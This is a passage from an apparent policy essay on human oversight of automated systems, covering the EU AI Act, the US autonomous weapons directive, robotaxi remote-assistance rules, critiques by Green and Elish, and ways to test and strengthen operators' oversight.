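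Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft. The act places them in a group of products with their own safety laws, and the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 14 out of the provisions that apply to this group. The EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those products, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) shows for civil aviation. Those rules could require something better suited to a fleet than a stop button, or something weaker.

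### US Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot, but the weapon must have shown adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions. However, a weapon can perform reliably in trials where its operators never have to question it.

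Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. It also criticises the directive for replacing "shall" with "will", which may weaken the legal obligation; a Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide. The first objection matters more here. A flexible standard can reasonably require less judgment for intercepting a missile than for attacking a building, but without criteria an outsider can't tell whether a particular crew exercised enough.

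Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The 2023 version exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks from this review, on the grounds that people can intervene. The Patriot does a similar job, and the shootings of 2003 are a reason to doubt that people can always intervene.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to the software that links the steps of an attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also treats the definition as unsettled. The definition matters to operators because software may have selected the target and discarded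 the alternatives before a person approves a launch, and testing only the weapon would miss that earlier stage.

### Rules for remote staff of driverless vehicles

California's 2018 rules required companies that test cars without a driver to keep a two-way link between each car and a remote operator. A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 adds a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and a voice link in each car. If emergency officials mark out an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

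These time limits clearly improve on requiring only a telephone line, which San Francisco's dispatchers already had in December 2025. But a company can send its cars an order within two minutes and still leave them stuck in traffic. The fireworks jam in San Francisco happened three days after the law took effect. A stricter rule would also measure how long the cars take to clear the area.

Germany's 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off a vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must propose the manoeuvres and supply the information needed to judge them. A later regulation sets technical qualifications for supervisors. These rules give the supervisor authority and some basis for a decision, although software that misinterprets the scene may propose only bad options. The law does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may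 oversee.

China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that allow autonomous taxis to operate in approved areas with at least one remote safety worker for every three vehicles. If Waymo had all 3,000 of its cars on the road in February 2026, the same ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as the company had.

A staff this large would cope easily with the illustrative blackout. An agent who takes 30 seconds to answer can serve five cars even if each asks for help every two minutes of driving. But a staffing ratio doesn't help when the network fails, as an expert suspected it had in Wuhan, and a fixed ratio requires just as many staff for software that needs help less often. It may also encourage companies to give each person three cars to watch, with the problems of watching for rare events, instead of letting all staff share the requests.

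### What the companies would not disclose

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, and all seven declined to say how often their remote staff intervene. His office reported the refusals in March without giving the companies' reasons. Aurora and Tesla also gave no average or worst-case figures for network delay.

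The office argues that lawmakers and the public need to know the frequency of interventions to assess safety. This is reasonable, but the number could mislead on its own, because a company could lower it by making its cars request help less often, even when they need it. Regulators would learn more from the frequency together with the longest waits, the share of wrong answers found in audits, and the number of cars that stopped without requesting help.

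Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. Half of its agents work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The office considers this a serious risk because road rules differ between countries. The concern is fair for a question about a school bus, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was working in the United States.

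### When a requirement for oversight does harm

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies also give officials a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both.

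Green mainly discusses officials who receive advice about individual people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Operators of machines sometimes do better, as did the crew that flew the faulty Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. We therefore have to establish whether people can oversee a system for each task, but this supports Green's remedy of demanding the evidence first.

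In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes a related injustice, in which operators are blamed for accidents they had little control over. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Two of her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

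The operator of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe partly fits the description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have watched the road, but Uber's decisions had made a lapse more likely.

Elish's account rests on a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Official investigators did criticise Uber's management and the design of the control room at Three Mile Island. The person closest to the problem may still be punished or blamed in the press, as in the Austin case, where a headline prematurely pointed to human error. If the real fault there was the ambiguous question, retraining the agent would leave everyone else facing the same question.

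The law can shift some of this burden. California police can now send a manufacturer notice of a traffic violation by its driverless car, and Germany requires a driverless vehicle's owner to insure its technical supervisor against liability. These measures give the people who design and staff the system a stronger reason to give operators more control, though neither measure does so itself.

### Testing the oversight as well as the machine

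Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They say people can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, or working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. A company can test the first by giving an operator a failing system, the second by inserting known errors into the work, and the third by comparing results with and without the person. Gaube and colleagues warn that regulators will find it hard to turn legal requirements into criteria of this kind.

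The easiest test to run without warning operators is to slip errors into their work. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes into its agents' live requests and count the wrong answers. If agents made mistakes 1% of the time, they would get through 300 tests without a mistake only about 5% of the time, so a clean run of 300 is good evidence that the rate is lower. A company with around 300 agents could do this with one test each. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests, or more than eight years at one test per agent per month. The result also applies only to scenes like those in the test, and agents who have heard about a surprising scene from colleagues will no longer be surprised by it.

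Tests of airport screening suggest that unannounced trials are much better at exposing weak oversight than at fixing it. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. After changes to training and procedures, another round in 2017 reportedly found a failure rate of about 80%. The two rounds may not have been equally difficult, so the figures don't measure progress precisely.

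A load test checks whether staff can cope with many requests at once. In nuclear regulation, the NRC accepted a plan in 2021 for three licensed operators to run up to 12 of NuScale's small reactors from one control room. The plan drew on simulator trials with crews. A regulator could similarly tie robotaxi staffing to a load test, letting a company add cars once its agents had kept waits below a set limit in a simulated blackout. The simulated cars would have to stop sending requests while they waited, as real ones do, or the test would exaggerate the queue. Simulator trials cannot show how staff would cope with an emergency that nobody thought to simulate.

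Telukunta and colleagues propose a continuous version for fleets of AI agents. A company sets an allowance for bad decisions and reduces the agents' autonomy as they use it up. This makes managers respond to a worsening record before an accident forces them to. But if less autonomy means more requests for approval, the measure will overload operators just when the machines are performing badly. For robotaxis, it would be safer to withdraw cars or shrink the service area. Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 organisations' publicly documented uses of AI agents and placed all of them in the lowest band of their scale. Public documents may omit many internal controls, and the scores don't show whether a higher band would mean fewer accidents.

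### Authority to suspend the service

Tests can reveal the signs of an overload, but this helps in an emergency only if someone on duty can act on those signs. Telukunta and colleagues borrow an idea from the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who wanted organisations to have a channel for sending urgent signals directly to someone with the power to respond, bypassing the usual hierarchy. San Francisco's mayor improvised such a channel in December 2025 by telephoning a chief executive. A company could instead give its incident manager the power to suspend the service and make sure that calls from the fire department reach that person.

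The 2003 North American blackout shows that operators need information as well as authority. Investigators concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the cascade. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers, but they did not know they needed to because their alarms had frozen.

Operators may also hesitate because stopping is costly and nobody will see the disaster they prevent. The task force that investigated the blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. A robotaxi company could protect its staff in the same way when a suspension turns out to be unnecessary. If nobody has suspended the service for two years, managers can't tell from the record whether there was no need or staff were afraid to do it. An unannounced drill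 in which suspending the service is the right decision would help them find out.
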